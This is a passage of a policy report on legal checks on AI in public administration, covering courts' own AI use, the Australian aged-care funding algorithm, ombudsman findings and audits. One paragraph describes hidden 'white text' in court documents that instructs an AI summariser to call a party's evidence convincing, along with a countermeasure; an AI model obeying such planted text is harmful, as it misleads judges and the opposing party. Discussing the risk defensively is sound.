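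| Judges cannot read code, and vendors want to keep it secret | More expert evidence and cross-examination, with code shown only to named people | Each side may have to pay for an expert |
| The agency holds nearly all the information | If there are signs of a wider fault, the agency has to explain how the system works and what results it produces | Somebody must find the signs first |
| Many people have the same complaint | Courts group the cases or choose a pilot case | People who never complained may gain nothing |

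Early disclosure by the agency would probably achieve the most for the effort involved. If the woman's lawyer asks whether a model summarised her file, the agency can answer easily, provided it has kept a record. Shifting the burden of explanation to the agency would achieve more but is a bigger step. It has parallels elsewhere in the law. For example, a court can already draw conclusions against a party that fails to call an obvious witness.

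None of this gives judges statistical expertise. Lord Sales has also raised the idea of a commission with technical staff, to which a court could refer a suspect algorithm. The commission could examine the code and run tests, which would be a much better way to assess a machine-learning score than hearing opposing experts hired by each side. Parliament would probably have to create and fund it.

### A fuller administrative record

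American law could deal with missing evidence by changing what agencies must record. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) starts from the long-standing problem that government needs expertise to handle complicated subjects, but expertise makes its decisions harder for courts and the public to follow. AI could make this problem worse, and agencies reported 3,611 uses of it in their 2025 inventory. Caputo thinks AI could also help if courts used it to search large records and find the assumptions behind a decision.

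The article proposes three legal changes. A "Model and System Dossier" would add each AI system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions to the record. A "material-model-change trigger" would identify updates so significant that they amount to amending the rule the system applies, and the agency would have to go through a legal process before making them. Under "deference to audit", judges would defer less to an agency's claim of expertise and check whether it had audited the tool against set standards for quality, fairness and accuracy.

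The dossier would fill a gap. In the missing-diagnosis case, it would identify the model version and show whether anyone had tested the model on long medical files. One set of tests could also serve thousands of cases, which is cheaper than having experts start again in each. But the dossier describes the system rather than the individual decision, so the agency would still have to keep the prompt and the audit trail in each case file. It would also have done little about Fox, who used a public chatbot without telling the head of the agency, so nobody would have written a dossier for it.

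Deferring to audits carries more risk. If an audit finds that a model's summaries are complete in 97% of files, a court has good reason to let the agency keep using the model, but not to uphold the refusal of a woman whose file is among the other 3%. If judges deferred on both questions, they would uphold bad decisions because the model's summaries are usually complete. Someone other than the agency would also have to set the standards, for the same reason that agencies should not classify their own tools unchecked.

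### Correcting the whole system

A claimant may get what they asked for while the fault that caused the problem remains. After Yorston sued, the ministry removed the column of conviction dates from his report and undertook to prepare any future reports for him specially. But when the High Court ruled, the ministry was still considering the underlying software fault, which was "complex and technical". Other people's reports could have contained the same error. Justice Cull thought the more pressing issue was why two kinds of report from the same system had been wrong, since courts use one of them in sentencing every day. Neither side had prepared arguments about that, so the court did not pursue it.

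The NEH ruling went much further because the claimants brought a class action. The government objected that the court would have to examine whether each grant concerned DEI. McMahon replied that this did not matter, because the same process had ended all the grants and an incorrect label did as much damage as a correct one. The order covers the whole class. The government must withdraw the notices and tell every affected recipient about the ruling in writing. It does not have to pay the grants immediately, and claimants who want money may need to bring a separate case in another court.

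A British court would find it harder to make such a ruling about a tool that is merely unreliable. In the 2021 case *A*, the UK Supreme Court held that a policy is unlawful if it requires officials to act unlawfully in a material and identifiable number of cases. A risk of unfair results is not enough. An agency could therefore argue that officials can use its summary tool lawfully by checking the file, even if many of them don't. Lord Sales defends this limit, partly because courts are poorly equipped to judge statistically how much unfairness is too much. This strengthens the argument for putting the burden of explanation on the agency, since its own figures may show that officials don't check.

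If a court finds a system unlawful, it must decide what to do about past and future cases. English judges have often said that the law must be obeyed even if chaos follows, but Lord Sales found it difficult to identify a case in which a court had ordered a remedy that it expected to cause chaos. He suggests orders that give the agency time to fix an expensive and generally effective system instead of scrapping it.

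That is reasonable if the court also protects people in the meantime. An office that decides 300 claims a day with a 10% error rate would make about another 3,750 wrong decisions in six months. The judge could let the system keep approving claims during that time but require an official to read the full file before refusing one.

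## Courts and tribunals that use AI themselves

Suppose the woman with the missing diagnosis appeals to a tribunal. The judge has 600 pages to read before the hearing and a language model that can summarise them in a minute. If this model also leaves out page 41 and the judge relies on the summary, the tribunal will repeat the mistake it should have corrected.

This is most likely if the agency and the tribunal use the same model. If two unrelated models each miss an important fact in 3% of files, and their mistakes are independent, both will fail in about nine of 10,000 appeals. One model used twice may fail on the same files both times, which could bring the number close to 300. Sharing a model is realistic, since HMRC and judges in England and Wales both have Microsoft's Copilot.

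Even if a tool were perfectly accurate, the parties would still be entitled to a decision by the person the law appointed to make it. Felsky and Eltis (2024), in *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts*, insist that no judge may delegate a decision to a clerk or a computer program, however capable. They wrote the guidelines for the Canadian Judicial Council, a body of chief justices. They also worry about who chooses a court's software, because the choice of training data affects what a model produces. In a benefits appeal, the government is one of the parties and may also buy the tribunal's AI.

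Independence also limits who can supervise judges. Felsky and Eltis argue that Canada's Parliament cannot give a government agency the power to oversee how the courts use AI. Courts therefore have to write most of the rules themselves.

### What the rules forbid and permit

| Body | Forbids | Permits | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative Review Tribunal, Australia | AI in review decisions or operational decisions; public AI tools | A Copilot trial for staff; AI for software development and cyber security | Internal policy that applies to staff and members |
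| Canadian Judicial Council | Delegating a decision to AI | AI that assists the judge, after an impact assessment | Advice to courts |
| Judiciary of England and Wales | Letting AI determine an outcome or displace a judge's reasoning; unapproved tools | Summaries and administrative work, if the judge checks the output | Guidance and a position statement, not legislation |
| New York state courts | AI for judicial decisions | Services on an approved list, after training | Mandatory for judges and staff |

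The Australian rule is the strictest, but its limits are unclear. In a statement updated in June 2026, the Administrative Review Tribunal says that it does not use AI for its "review decision-making function" and does not intend to. It does not explain where that function begins, so a member might regard asking an approved tool for a timeline of someone's illness as preparation rather than part of that function.

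The Canadian guidelines are stricter for the people who introduce a tool. Court administrators must first make a "comprehensive, formal, and impartial" assessment of its effects on judicial independence, workload, privacy and access to justice, and must keep the assessment up to date. The tool must also provide understandable explanations of its output. But these are only guidelines, and courts have adopted them unevenly. *Canadian Lawyer survey* (Mach, 2026) received replies from 21 of 51 courts. Eleven said the guidelines shaped how their judges approach AI, but only three had rules for law clerks, who often do the research.

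In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) covers judges, tribunal members and their staff. It recommends against using AI for legal research or analysis, and tells judges they "must always read the underlying documents". The judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) followed in October. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) reports that judges may now use only approved tools with web access turned off, and must verify every output they use in judicial work.

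The English position may become less restrictive. In *Using artificial intelligence to improve justice services* (2026), HM Courts and Tribunals Service, which runs the courts, expects that AI may in future "assist with certain aspects of judicial decision-making", though a judge would still make the final determination. Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, has said that replacing judges with AI would need legislation.

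The New York State Unified Court System's *Interim Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) imposes requirements on every judge and employee. According to a summary of the same title by Universidad de los Andes, a Colombian university, the policy bans the use of AI for judicial decisions.

California's binding rule on generative AI in courts leaves out the most important use, which is by judges deciding cases. Rule 10.430 required every court that allows generative AI to adopt a policy by 15 December 2025. It covers court staff for any purpose, but judges only for work outside their adjudicative role (Hill, 2025, *Rule and Standard for Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Court-Related Work*). A separate standard covers judging, but California's standards are recommendations.

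None of these bodies gives parties a general right to know that a judge used AI. The English guidance states that judges are "not generally obliged" to describe their preparatory work. The California rule requires a label on work that a court provides to the public, but only if the work consists "entirely" of AI output (Judicial Council of California, 2025), so a court could avoid the label by rewriting one paragraph.

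### Five tasks, from transcription to reasons

| Task | Failure to expect | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Drops a "not", or mishears an interpreter | Keep the recording and let the parties correct the transcript |
| Scheduling | Sends a complicated case to a short hearing, or to a decision on paper | Let a party ask a person to change the route |
| Summarising evidence | Leaves out a fact, or follows instructions hidden in a document | The judge reads the documents, and the parties see the summary |
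| Legal research | Invents a case, or misses a recent one | Open every case in an official database |
| Drafting reasons | Gives reasons that were not the judge's own | The judge decides and notes the main reasons first |

Transcription carries the least risk because anyone can compare the text with the recording. The UK's immigration tribunal is testing a tool that turns speech at hearings into case notes. The Justice AI Unit's *Justice Transcribe in Courts* reports that judges prepare decisions faster, but gives no figures for time saved or errors. The tribunal should find out the error rate before it expands the trial, because it may disbelieve an asylum seeker over a single wrong date.

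Scheduling also looks harmless and often is, but the choice of hearing can affect the result. *UK government trials AI tools in courts to cut backlog* (Bicer, 2026) reports that the government plans to give Crown Court judges a system that identifies cases ready for trial and groups similar hearings. The Administrative Justice Council, which oversees the tribunal system, wants tribunals to go further. It thinks software could sort cases, flag missing evidence and suggest the type of hearing, according to the Law Gazette. A warning about a missing medical report could save an appellant a wasted trip. But a person who writes badly has no chance to explain in person if the case is decided on paper.

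Using AI to summarise cases is a bigger step. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that UK immigration judges have been trained to use a restricted version of Copilot. It can outline the case, summarise the evidence, build a timeline and list the issues in dispute, then use that list to fill in a decision template. The judges have been told not to use it for analysis. But choosing the issues is part of the analysis, and if the list omits one, the template will have no heading for it and the judge may overlook it.

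Lord Justice Dingemans, who leads the tribunals, argues that judges will arrive at hearings better prepared. That is plausible if they also read the file, but immigration judges have two weeks after a hearing to deliver a decision, so some will be tempted to skim it.

The parties can also manipulate an AI summary. The English guidance warns of "white text", words that a computer can detect but a human reader cannot see. A party could use it to instruct the AI tool to describe that party's evidence as convincing. Staff can remove the hidden text by uploading scans of the printed pages, which contain only what a person would see.

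In 2025 a tax tribunal judge, Christopher McNall, used Copilot to summarise the documents in a case. According to his account, quoted in Legal Futures' *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling*, he treated the summaries as a first draft, satisfied himself that they were accurate and did no legal research with AI. The case was a good one for a first attempt because, as Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling* reports, he was deciding a procedural point on paper, without witnesses or any question about someone's honesty. The woman's appeal would be much less suitable because it depends on medical evidence.

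The best figures on invented material come from the Superior Court of Quebec. From December 2025 to March 2026, 22 volunteer judges used AI tools that drew on sources such as the civil and criminal codes and could not search the web. The judges were not allowed to draft rulings with them. Mach reports fewer than ten documented hallucinations in 893 sessions, or about 1% at most. That is encouraging, but the figure includes only errors that someone noticed, and the judges used the tools more for revising and translating text than for research. They found the tools unreliable for specialised legal research.

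Asking a chatbot is an unreliable way to check a citation. In a South African case in January 2025, Judge Bezuidenhout entered a doubtful citation into ChatGPT, and the output stated that the case existed and was relevant. Both statements were false, according to ITWeb's *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready*. Newer models would probably do better, but looking up the case itself takes only a minute.

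Drafting reasons is the riskiest task to give an AI tool, because judges partly test a decision by writing the reasons for it. Birss used ChatGPT for part of a judgment in 2023, but only for a passage where he "knew the answer" and could recognise an acceptable one, according to a remark quoted in Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026). A judge who asks for reasons before deciding cannot check them in this way.

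AI can also check a judge's draft. The immigration tribunal's tool can compare a decision with the evidence and point out omissions. This helps if the judge then reconsiders the decision, but does harm if the judge only adds a sentence about the missing point, because the ruling becomes harder to appeal without being better considered. The tribunal could count how often a flagged omission changes the result. If it never does, the tool is probably improving only the wording.

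### Challenging a ruling because the judge used AI

Someone who objects to a judge's use of AI must show more than the use itself. South African judge Ingrid Opperman has drawn the line between AI as an assistant and AI as "decision-maker or verifier of last instance". In 2024 Colombia's Constitutional Court examined a ruling about an autistic child's medical costs in which the judge had consulted ChatGPT. It found no breach of due process, because the judge had reached the decision before consulting the chatbot.

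Canadian decisions about visa officers suggest that proving this could be hard. Mondaq describes two failed challenges to the use of Chinook, the spreadsheet software from the *Haghshenas* case. In *Espinosa Cotacachi* (2024), the applicant argued that the officer must have relied on the software because the refusals for all her family members were so similar. The Federal Court replied that the family had submitted the same documents, and that it would have been more worrying if the reasons had differed. In *Pjetracaj* (2025), there was no evidence that the officer had used Chinook. The court required "clear evidence" that the software had made the decision unfair or unreasonable.

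Mondaq's commentary predicts similar burdens in challenges to judges and tribunals. These would be harder to meet than in a challenge to an immigration department, which an applicant can at least ask for its records. Courts generally protect a judge's notes and deliberations from disclosure, and a party cannot normally question the judge. Unless the judge volunteers the information, clear evidence may be impossible to get.

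A party will usually do better by challenging the error itself. In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out mistakes, including inaccurate quotations. The lawyers did not have to prove that AI had been used, and the judges disclosed only later that an intern and a law clerk had used it. Similarly, the woman could appeal on the ground that the tribunal ignored page 41, whether a person or an AI tool overlooked it. This does not help a party who complains that a plausible ruling was never really the judge's own.

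### More cases, and longer ones

Courts have a strong practical reason to want AI because the people who appear before them already use it. Boughey (2026) writes in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that language models have "drastically increased" the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. The workload of Australia's Fair Work Commission, which handles employment disputes, has risen by 70% in three years. The Commission named generative AI as one cause, according to The Next Web's *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload*, but that does not show how much of the rise is due to AI.

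Backlogs can also grow for other reasons. In 2026 EIN, an immigration law information service, reported that the UK's immigration tribunal had 139,000 open cases, up 86% in a year, and took an average of 58 weeks to conclude an appeal. New appeals were outpacing decisions, which could happen even without anyone using a chatbot.

In *Hancox v Sutherland*, a man without a lawyer filed a 300-page written argument two days before a hearing at the UK's Employment Appeal Tribunal. It ran to 132,000 words, which would take almost nine hours to read at 250 words a minute. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *EAT Guidance On The Use Of AI By Unrepresented Parties* (2026) recounts that he had given the other side until 4pm the next day to point out mistakes. He admitted that ChatGPT had produced the document and that much of it lacked credibility. The tribunal did not rely on the document, and ruled that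 parties must check their own documents as thoroughly as they reasonably can.

Chatbots also help people who would otherwise have no advice. *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case* (Rose, 2026) reports Birss's view that people without lawyers often explain their cases more clearly with AI. He suggests limiting the explanation to perhaps five pages, with as many supporting documents as the person wants. The Administrative Court in England already has page limits, including 25 pages for a skeleton argument. *New Judicial Review Guidance Explained* (Lancefield, 2026) lists penalties for careless use of AI, ranging from costs to contempt proceedings.

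The Administrative Justice Council would rather increase capacity. Legal Futures' *Introducing AI "should be next phase of tribunal reform"* reports that the Council sees AI as a continuation of the £1.3 billion programme to digitise the courts. The argument is reasonable, since a claimant who waits 58 weeks for a careful human decision may have no money in the meantime. But the Administrative Justice Council (2026) acknowledges that its review did not capture the experience of unrepresented appellants, who would find it hardest to notice a bad summary. Tribunals should try page limits first, because they cost almost nothing and carry no risk of AI misreading a medical file.

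### What tribunals could do now

Judges could tell the parties when AI has summarised evidence or supplied wording for the reasons. A summary is easy to share before the hearing, and the parties can check it because they know the file best. The usual objection is that judges do not have to reveal a clerk's memo either, and that a losing party might appeal over any mention of AI. As with agencies' notices, judges could leave out minor uses such as transcription.

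Few courts can assess these tools alone. The Superior Court of Quebec has no dedicated AI expert because it depends on the justice ministry for staff. It also found that a supplier's update can change how a tool behaves. The Quebec Court of Appeal barred its judges and staff from using AI legal software after several judges tested it, and told Mach that it lacked the resources to evaluate and deploy such tools. England's central steering group, which must consider every new judicial AI product, is a better model for small tribunals. A shared team of technical advisers could test a product for all of them. The team should answer to the judges rather than to a ministry, because the ministry would be connected to one side in many appeals.

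The same advisers could help tribunals examine the agency's tool. Many tribunals can already order an agency to produce relevant documents, which in the woman's appeal would include the audit trail and any test results. The agency may never have tested the model, so tribunals also need the power to order a test, or to give the AI summary no weight until the agency has done one.

The tribunal can read the medical file and decide her case again without waiting for any of this. The test results matter more for people who received the same kind of summary and never appealed.

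## Ombudsmen and auditors

Ombudsmen and auditors can investigate an AI tool without waiting for someone to sue, and they can look beyond one person's file. They can read an agency's test results, emails and complaint records to examine how the tool has treated everyone, including people who received a bad summary and never appealed. But most can only recommend changes, so an agency can receive a damning report and leave the tool as it was.

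### Investigating a whole system

Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, investigated the Targeted Compliance Framework, a system that checks whether unemployed people attend appointments and look for work. Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’* (2025) says the system automatically cancelled 964 payments between April 2022 and July 2024. Anderson's report, subtitled *When the Law Is Changed but the System Isn't*, found the cancellations unlawful, according to Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman finds cancellation of income support payments under Target Compliance Framework*. A court could have reached the same conclusion only if one of the people affected had sued, which is hard for someone who has just lost their income.

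The Ombudsman's 2021 report on Robodebt, quoted on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2021), describes how such an investigation works. Over about a year, the office sent Services Australia questions and formal requests for information. It also investigated individual complaints about missing records, slow reassessments and interest charges. It based its analysis on the material the agency provided.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's dependence on the agency it is investigating is a weakness. A senior official misled the Ombudsman's office during its 2017 investigation of Robodebt, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later named the office among the institutional checks that had done nothing to hinder the scheme.

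Agencies usually accept the Commonwealth Ombudsman's recommendations but are slower to act on them. The Ombudsman's *Did They Do What They Said They Would?* (2022) followed up 77 recommendations from reports published between July 2019 and June 2021. Agencies had accepted 73 and implemented 32, or 44% of those they accepted. The newest recommendation was 15 months old when the follow-up came out, though some changes take years. *Actions Speak*, the Ombudsman's report on a later round, found that agencies accepted 69 of 75 recommendations.

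### How the aged care tool sets funding

Anderson's largest investigation of an algorithm so far concerns Support at Home, the Australian programme that pays for care so that older people can stay out of nursing homes. The programme began on 1 November 2025. An assessor visits or calls the applicant and completes the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a long digital questionnaire about their health, abilities and circumstances. One algorithm then uses the answers to put the applicant in a funding class, and another determines how urgently they need help.

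Ongoing support has eight levels, worth from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. A person placed one level too low or too high loses or gains about A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year.

The priority algorithm can do as much harm as the funding one. SBS News' *'Never seen anything so complicated'* describes the case of John Wilson, a 91-year-old who was given the second-highest funding level, A$58,000 a year, which was more than his family expected. But the tool rated him a low priority, and his family learned he would wait ten months. He died in late April 2026, three weeks before the money came through.

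The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026), which runs the system, released internal papers under freedom of information law that explain the funding algorithm. It works in three layers:

1. It identifies what the person can and cannot do.
2. It assesses how well the help they already have meets their needs.
3. It adjusts for "compounding factors", which make someone's care more complicated than that of others with similar abilities and help.

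The Aged Care Rules, which have legal force, set out the first two layers. The third layer uses regression equations, which give each factor a numerical weight and combine them. The Rules omit these equations, so a family could not calculate the result itself until the department published more.

A tool like this can reach a bad result from accurate answers. In *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*, Rintoul reports a case that Senator David Pocock described in parliament. A man with very poor sight could reach the toilet because he knew his house, but he could not see whether things were dirty or which medicines he was taking. The algorithm treated him as mobile and continent and put him on level two. Pocock said any experienced clinician would have chosen level four. The man's daughter moved in and used up her long service leave while he waited for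 a reassessment.

The way the department built the algorithm may explain some of these errors. Experts looked at sets of answers and estimated how much support each person would need. The algorithm reproduces their judgments, so if they undervalued a need, it will too. According to the Hindustan Times article, the best method would have been to record what care people received and whether it kept them well. The algorithm also draws on 11 separate clinical tests, each with its own error rate.

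The data came mainly from a three-month trial in 2023 with 22,002 assessments. The department hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review them. Assessors completed the depression scale and two incontinence scales for fewer than 3% of people, probably because few others met the criteria for those tests. They also rarely tested memory and thinking in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to.

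Taylor Fry assessed only whether the data were fit for building a classification system, mainly one that would run alongside funding assessments without determining the funding. It did not review the model. It advised that such a system should first run for a period without affecting anyone's funding, and it explicitly left open whether the algorithm would be good enough to replace a human decision-maker.

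### How assessors lost the override

Liao writes in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that the department's early guidance had promised assessors an override. But Rintoul reports that the government had decided in its 2024–25 budget process that nobody could override the classification. On 31 October 2025, the day before the new system began, officials prepared to phone the assessment organisations about a change to the manual.

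From then on, assessors could override the tool only to recommend a nursing home place or a short-term programme, such as end-of-life care. They could not move someone from level three to level four of ongoing home support. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing based this restriction on the Aged Care Act, which requires officials to classify people by the criteria in the Rules. The department read those criteria as allowing no result other than the algorithm's, so the official who legally made the decision had to adopt that result.

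The override button stayed on the screen, but the department planned to monitor who used it and to raise improper use with the assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts. It would take a "supportive and educational approach" at first, but an assessor whose employer depends on such a contract has a good reason not to use the button.

Officials expected to be asked how anyone would know the algorithm was right once assessors could no longer use clinical judgement. The suggested answer in their briefing notes was to cite the 22,000 trial assessments and point out that assessors still used their judgement when filling in the questionnaire. The trial is weak support for removing the override, because the consultants who reviewed its data had declined to say whether the human could be removed from the process. Judgement at the questionnaire stage would have helped the man with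 poor sight only if the assessor had given false answers to get him the right level.

An applicant who disagrees with a decision has 28 days to ask the department for an internal review. Reviewers may uphold, change or replace the decision, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Guide to Aged Care Law*. Presumably they have to apply the same criteria as other decision-makers. If so, they can correct a wrong answer in the questionnaire but not a wrong weight in the equations.

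### What the review figures show

Requests for internal review rose quickly. The department had resolved two of 414 requests by 23 January 2026, according to *Aged care assessment failures escalate as review requests surge*, a statement from The Nationals, an opposition party. The total later reached 989, which SBS News dates to March, compared with 170 or 178 (sources differ) in all of 2024–25 under the old system. Liao reports that the department had finished 606 of the 989 by early June.

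| Outcome | Reviews | Share of the 606 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision changed | 132 | 22% |
| Decision affirmed | 92 | 15% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| Applicant had no legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Unexplained | 65 | 11% |

The four published outcomes add up to 541, which leaves 65 reviews unaccounted for. The withdrawals are also hard to interpret, because some people may have got what they wanted from a new assessment, while others may have given up or died during the review, which typically takes 90 days.

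Of the 224 decisions that reviewers either upheld or changed, they changed 132 (59%). Health minister Mark Butler called the number of changed decisions "vanishingly small", and it is less than 0.1% of the roughly 200,000 assessments done in a year. Neither percentage measures how often assessments are wrong, because people who ask for a review are not typical. Many people with a good case never ask, often because they do not know why they got the level they did.

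Hal Swerissen, a professor of public health, told SBS News that he had conservatively estimated the error rate at within 1%. No public data are available to check this. If the rate were exactly 1%, about 2,000 people a year would get the wrong result, roughly 15 times the number whose decisions the reviewers had changed.

### What the Ombudsman found

Anderson, the ombudsman, began investigating the aged care tool in April 2026. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported that he was looking at complaints about the system, not at the algorithm. Critics thought this distinction was absurd, and they turned out to be partly right.

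His report of 26 October ran to 104 pages. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) gives his main conclusion, that the department had administered the system unreasonably. That article and UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* describe these findings:

- The law gave assessors no authority to replace a result, even one they judged clinically inappropriate.
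- Public information did not adequately explain how answers became results, which made the tool a "technological black box".
- The department's statements about trials and consultation gave the impression that they concerned the current tool. They had concerned earlier versions and an earlier law.
- The department had not enforced the quality-control terms in its contracts with assessment organisations, or checked that every assessor had the required clinical qualifications.
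- It had not followed the Robodebt royal commission's two recommendations on automated decisions.

SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) adds that the department had made too little use of complaints to detect faults. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports that Anderson also thought officials "may still not" understand key parts of the legal framework they had created.

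On 19 October 2025, twelve days before the override ended, an official wrote in an email that it would be possible to open the algorithm to independent experts, as the royal commission had called for, because it "is not a black box model". That statement and the black-box finding can both be true, because an expert could have read the equations but the department had not published them. The department released information about the funding algorithm only on 6 October 2026, nearly a year after the email and 20 days before the Ombudsman's report. Anderson welcomed the release but could not yet tell whether outsiders could use it to reproduce a person's result.

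The finding about Robodebt is fair on the recommendation to explain the algorithm in plain language and publish it, since the department could have done both at any time. It is harsher on the recommendation to create a body to audit automated decisions across government, because the department could not have done that by itself and the government had promised only to consider it.

Anderson made ten recommendations. The most important would change the law to let officials substitute their own decision if a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. He also called for an independent clinical evaluation, a full review of the legislation and the rules behind the algorithm, clearer information about how to challenge a decision, and stronger audits.

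### The department's defence

The government has made a serious case for the tool. Money for aged care is limited, and the government wants to share it out consistently. HelloCare (2026) reports that aged care minister Sam Rae also claimed in March that waits for an assessment had fallen from as long as ten months to consistently under one month. That overstates the improvement, because it compares the longest waits before the change with typical waits after it. In October 2025, just before the change, the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days. Cutting that to under a month would still help a lot of people, but allowing an override would not obviously have prevented the shorter waits.

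On accuracy, the department cited the 22,000 trial assessments and more than 200,000 completed in 2024–25, which it had used to adjust the algorithm. Its secretary, Blair Comley, acknowledged to senators that it was hard to say whether the final version was "97 per cent the same" as the one the department had tested. He argued that evaluation now tends to examine each step in building something, not only the finished product.

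Checking each step is good practice, but it cannot replace checking the result. Suppose a late change lowers the weight for memory loss by a few points. The algorithm would be almost identical to the tested one, but thousands of people with dementia who were just above the threshold for a level could fall below it.

The department has also blamed wrong results on the assessors who enter the answers, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. It may sometimes be right, but this explanation makes the Ombudsman's finding about qualifications more serious, because a department that believes assessors cause the errors has good reason to check their qualifications.

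The argument is unsettled because nobody has measured how often the tool is wrong. The department told senators in June that no outside clinicians, care providers or advocates had audited the tool's actual results. The Ombudsman did not test them either. Orange City Life reports that he regarded many of the results as inappropriate, but complaints can show only what kinds of errors happen, not how often.

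### The fight over restoring the override

According to EconoTimes, the department only "noted" the recommendation to restore the override. It pointed instead to an escalation process for complex cases, in which assessors refer a doubtful result to the department. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of how the tool sets funding and priority, which will report in the first half of 2027.

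The opposition's health spokeswoman, Anne Ruston, had already introduced a bill to let qualified assessors vary a result they think is wrong. The bill would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and allow a new assessment for anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who believes the tool's result was wrong. Aged Care Insite reports that the Senate passed the bill, but the government then moved to shut down debate on it. In November, a Senate committee's interim report called for immediate legislation to the same effect, according to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026).

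People as old as John Wilson cannot wait for a report in 2027, although the argument for waiting for the review is reasonable. If the equations undervalue poor sight, correcting them helps everyone with poor sight, including people whose assessor would not have used an override. Restoring the override may also bring back some of the old regional differences.

A temporary override could address much of this concern. An assessor would give written reasons for raising someone's level, and the department would check a sample and publish the rates by region. The reasons would also help the independent review by showing where clinicians most often disagree with the algorithm.

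Cost is a weaker objection than it seems. *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), a Senate submission by the Inspector-General of Aged Care, who monitors the aged care system, puts the public cost of a nursing home place at around A$123,000 a year, compared with A$30,000 for support at home. Keeping one person out of a nursing home for a year would save about A$93,000, enough to move between four and 17 other people up a level. These figures are averages, and nursing home residents tend to need more care, so the true saving is probably smaller.

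### Auditing the paperwork

Auditors normally start from what an agency spends and what its rules require. In aged care, the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) could examine the A$1.5 billion in five-year contracts for assessments that the department awarded in December 2024. But ANAO's *Aged care single assessment system* lists the subject only as a potential audit.

In 2026 the US Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), examined five of the IRS's high-impact AI tools. Two had no impact assessment, and four had no records of data quality tests.

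Findings like these are hard to dispute because they concern only whether a document exists. When a record of data testing is missing, neither the auditor nor a taxpayer can check the test, and the next team to work on the tool may have to start again. The missing record does not prove that nobody tested the data. Nor do complete records prove that a tool works well, since it could still select the wrong taxpayers. GAO's check of the Homeland Security inventory had the same limit.

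Auditors need access to records even when they only review paperwork. GAO has a legal right to federal agencies' records, but some agencies have withheld them. It can sue to get them, but it may not win. In 2002 a judge dismissed its lawsuit for records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force because the head of GAO had no standing to sue.

### Testing whether the tool is right

An audit of accuracy would take more work than either the Ombudsman's investigation or the tax audit, but the method is not complicated. For the aged care tool, it could go like this:

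1. Draw 400 completed assessments at random, with extra cases from groups that may do badly, such as people with dementia or poor sight.
2. Have two experienced clinicians visit each person and separately choose a level, without seeing the algorithm's. A third settles any disagreement.
3. Have the clinicians fill in the questionnaire again, and run the algorithm on their answers.
4. A year later, compare how many people at each level have gone into hospital or a nursing home.

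The third step would settle whether the assessors or the algorithm caused the errors. Suppose 40 of the 400 people were given the wrong level. If the clinicians' answers produce the right level for 25 of them, the original assessors probably made those mistakes, and better training should help. For the other 15, the algorithm gets the level wrong even with good answers, so only an override or a change to the equations will help.

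Clinicians disagree with each other too, so the auditor has to report how often. If two clinicians choose different levels for 15% of people, an algorithm that disagrees with each of them 15% of the time is no less consistent than a second clinician. The sample also has to be large enough for the error rate being measured. If the auditor finds 40 errors in 400 random cases, the true rate is probably between roughly 7% and 13%, which is precise enough to act on. If the rate is nearer Swerissen's 1%, the auditor would expect to find only four errors, and could conclude only that the true rate is probably between about 0.3% and 2.5%.

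To do this, an auditor needs the exact version of the algorithm in use, including its equations, and staff who can run it. It also needs hospital and nursing home records, which the agency under audit may not hold, and clear authority to judge whether results are correct. Ombudsmen usually examine whether an agency behaved reasonably, which is a separate question from whether its tool is accurate. Few ombudsmen employ clinicians or statisticians, so a shared technical team, like the one tribunals need, could do the testing for several of them.

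The agency should then have to reply. A law could give it 90 days to publicly accept or refuse each recommendation, with reasons and a date for each change, and require the auditor to check a year later. The department could still refuse to restore the override, but it could not just "note" the recommendation. The Inspector-General of Aged Care has asked the government to act on the Ombudsman's findings within six months of their release. That deadline would fall on 26 April 2027, possibly before the independent review reports.

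## Regulators and rules for particular sectors

A regulator can often order an agency to change its tool and can sometimes fine the agency, whereas an ombudsman can only recommend the change. But each regulator enforces only its own body of law, so a tool may be subject to several regulators or to none.

In Australia, a regulator can lose oversight of personal information when one agency gives it to another. IBTimes UK's *Australian Government Agencies Shared Citizens' Bank, Welfare, and Tax Data* reports that at least ten federal agencies have shared information with the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission, which supports a taskforce on fraud against government programmes. The benefits agency authorised the Commission to obtain details of people's claims, assets and bank accounts. The Commission is not subject to the Privacy Act, although its protocols commit it to following the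 Act's principles where these are reasonably consistent with its functions.

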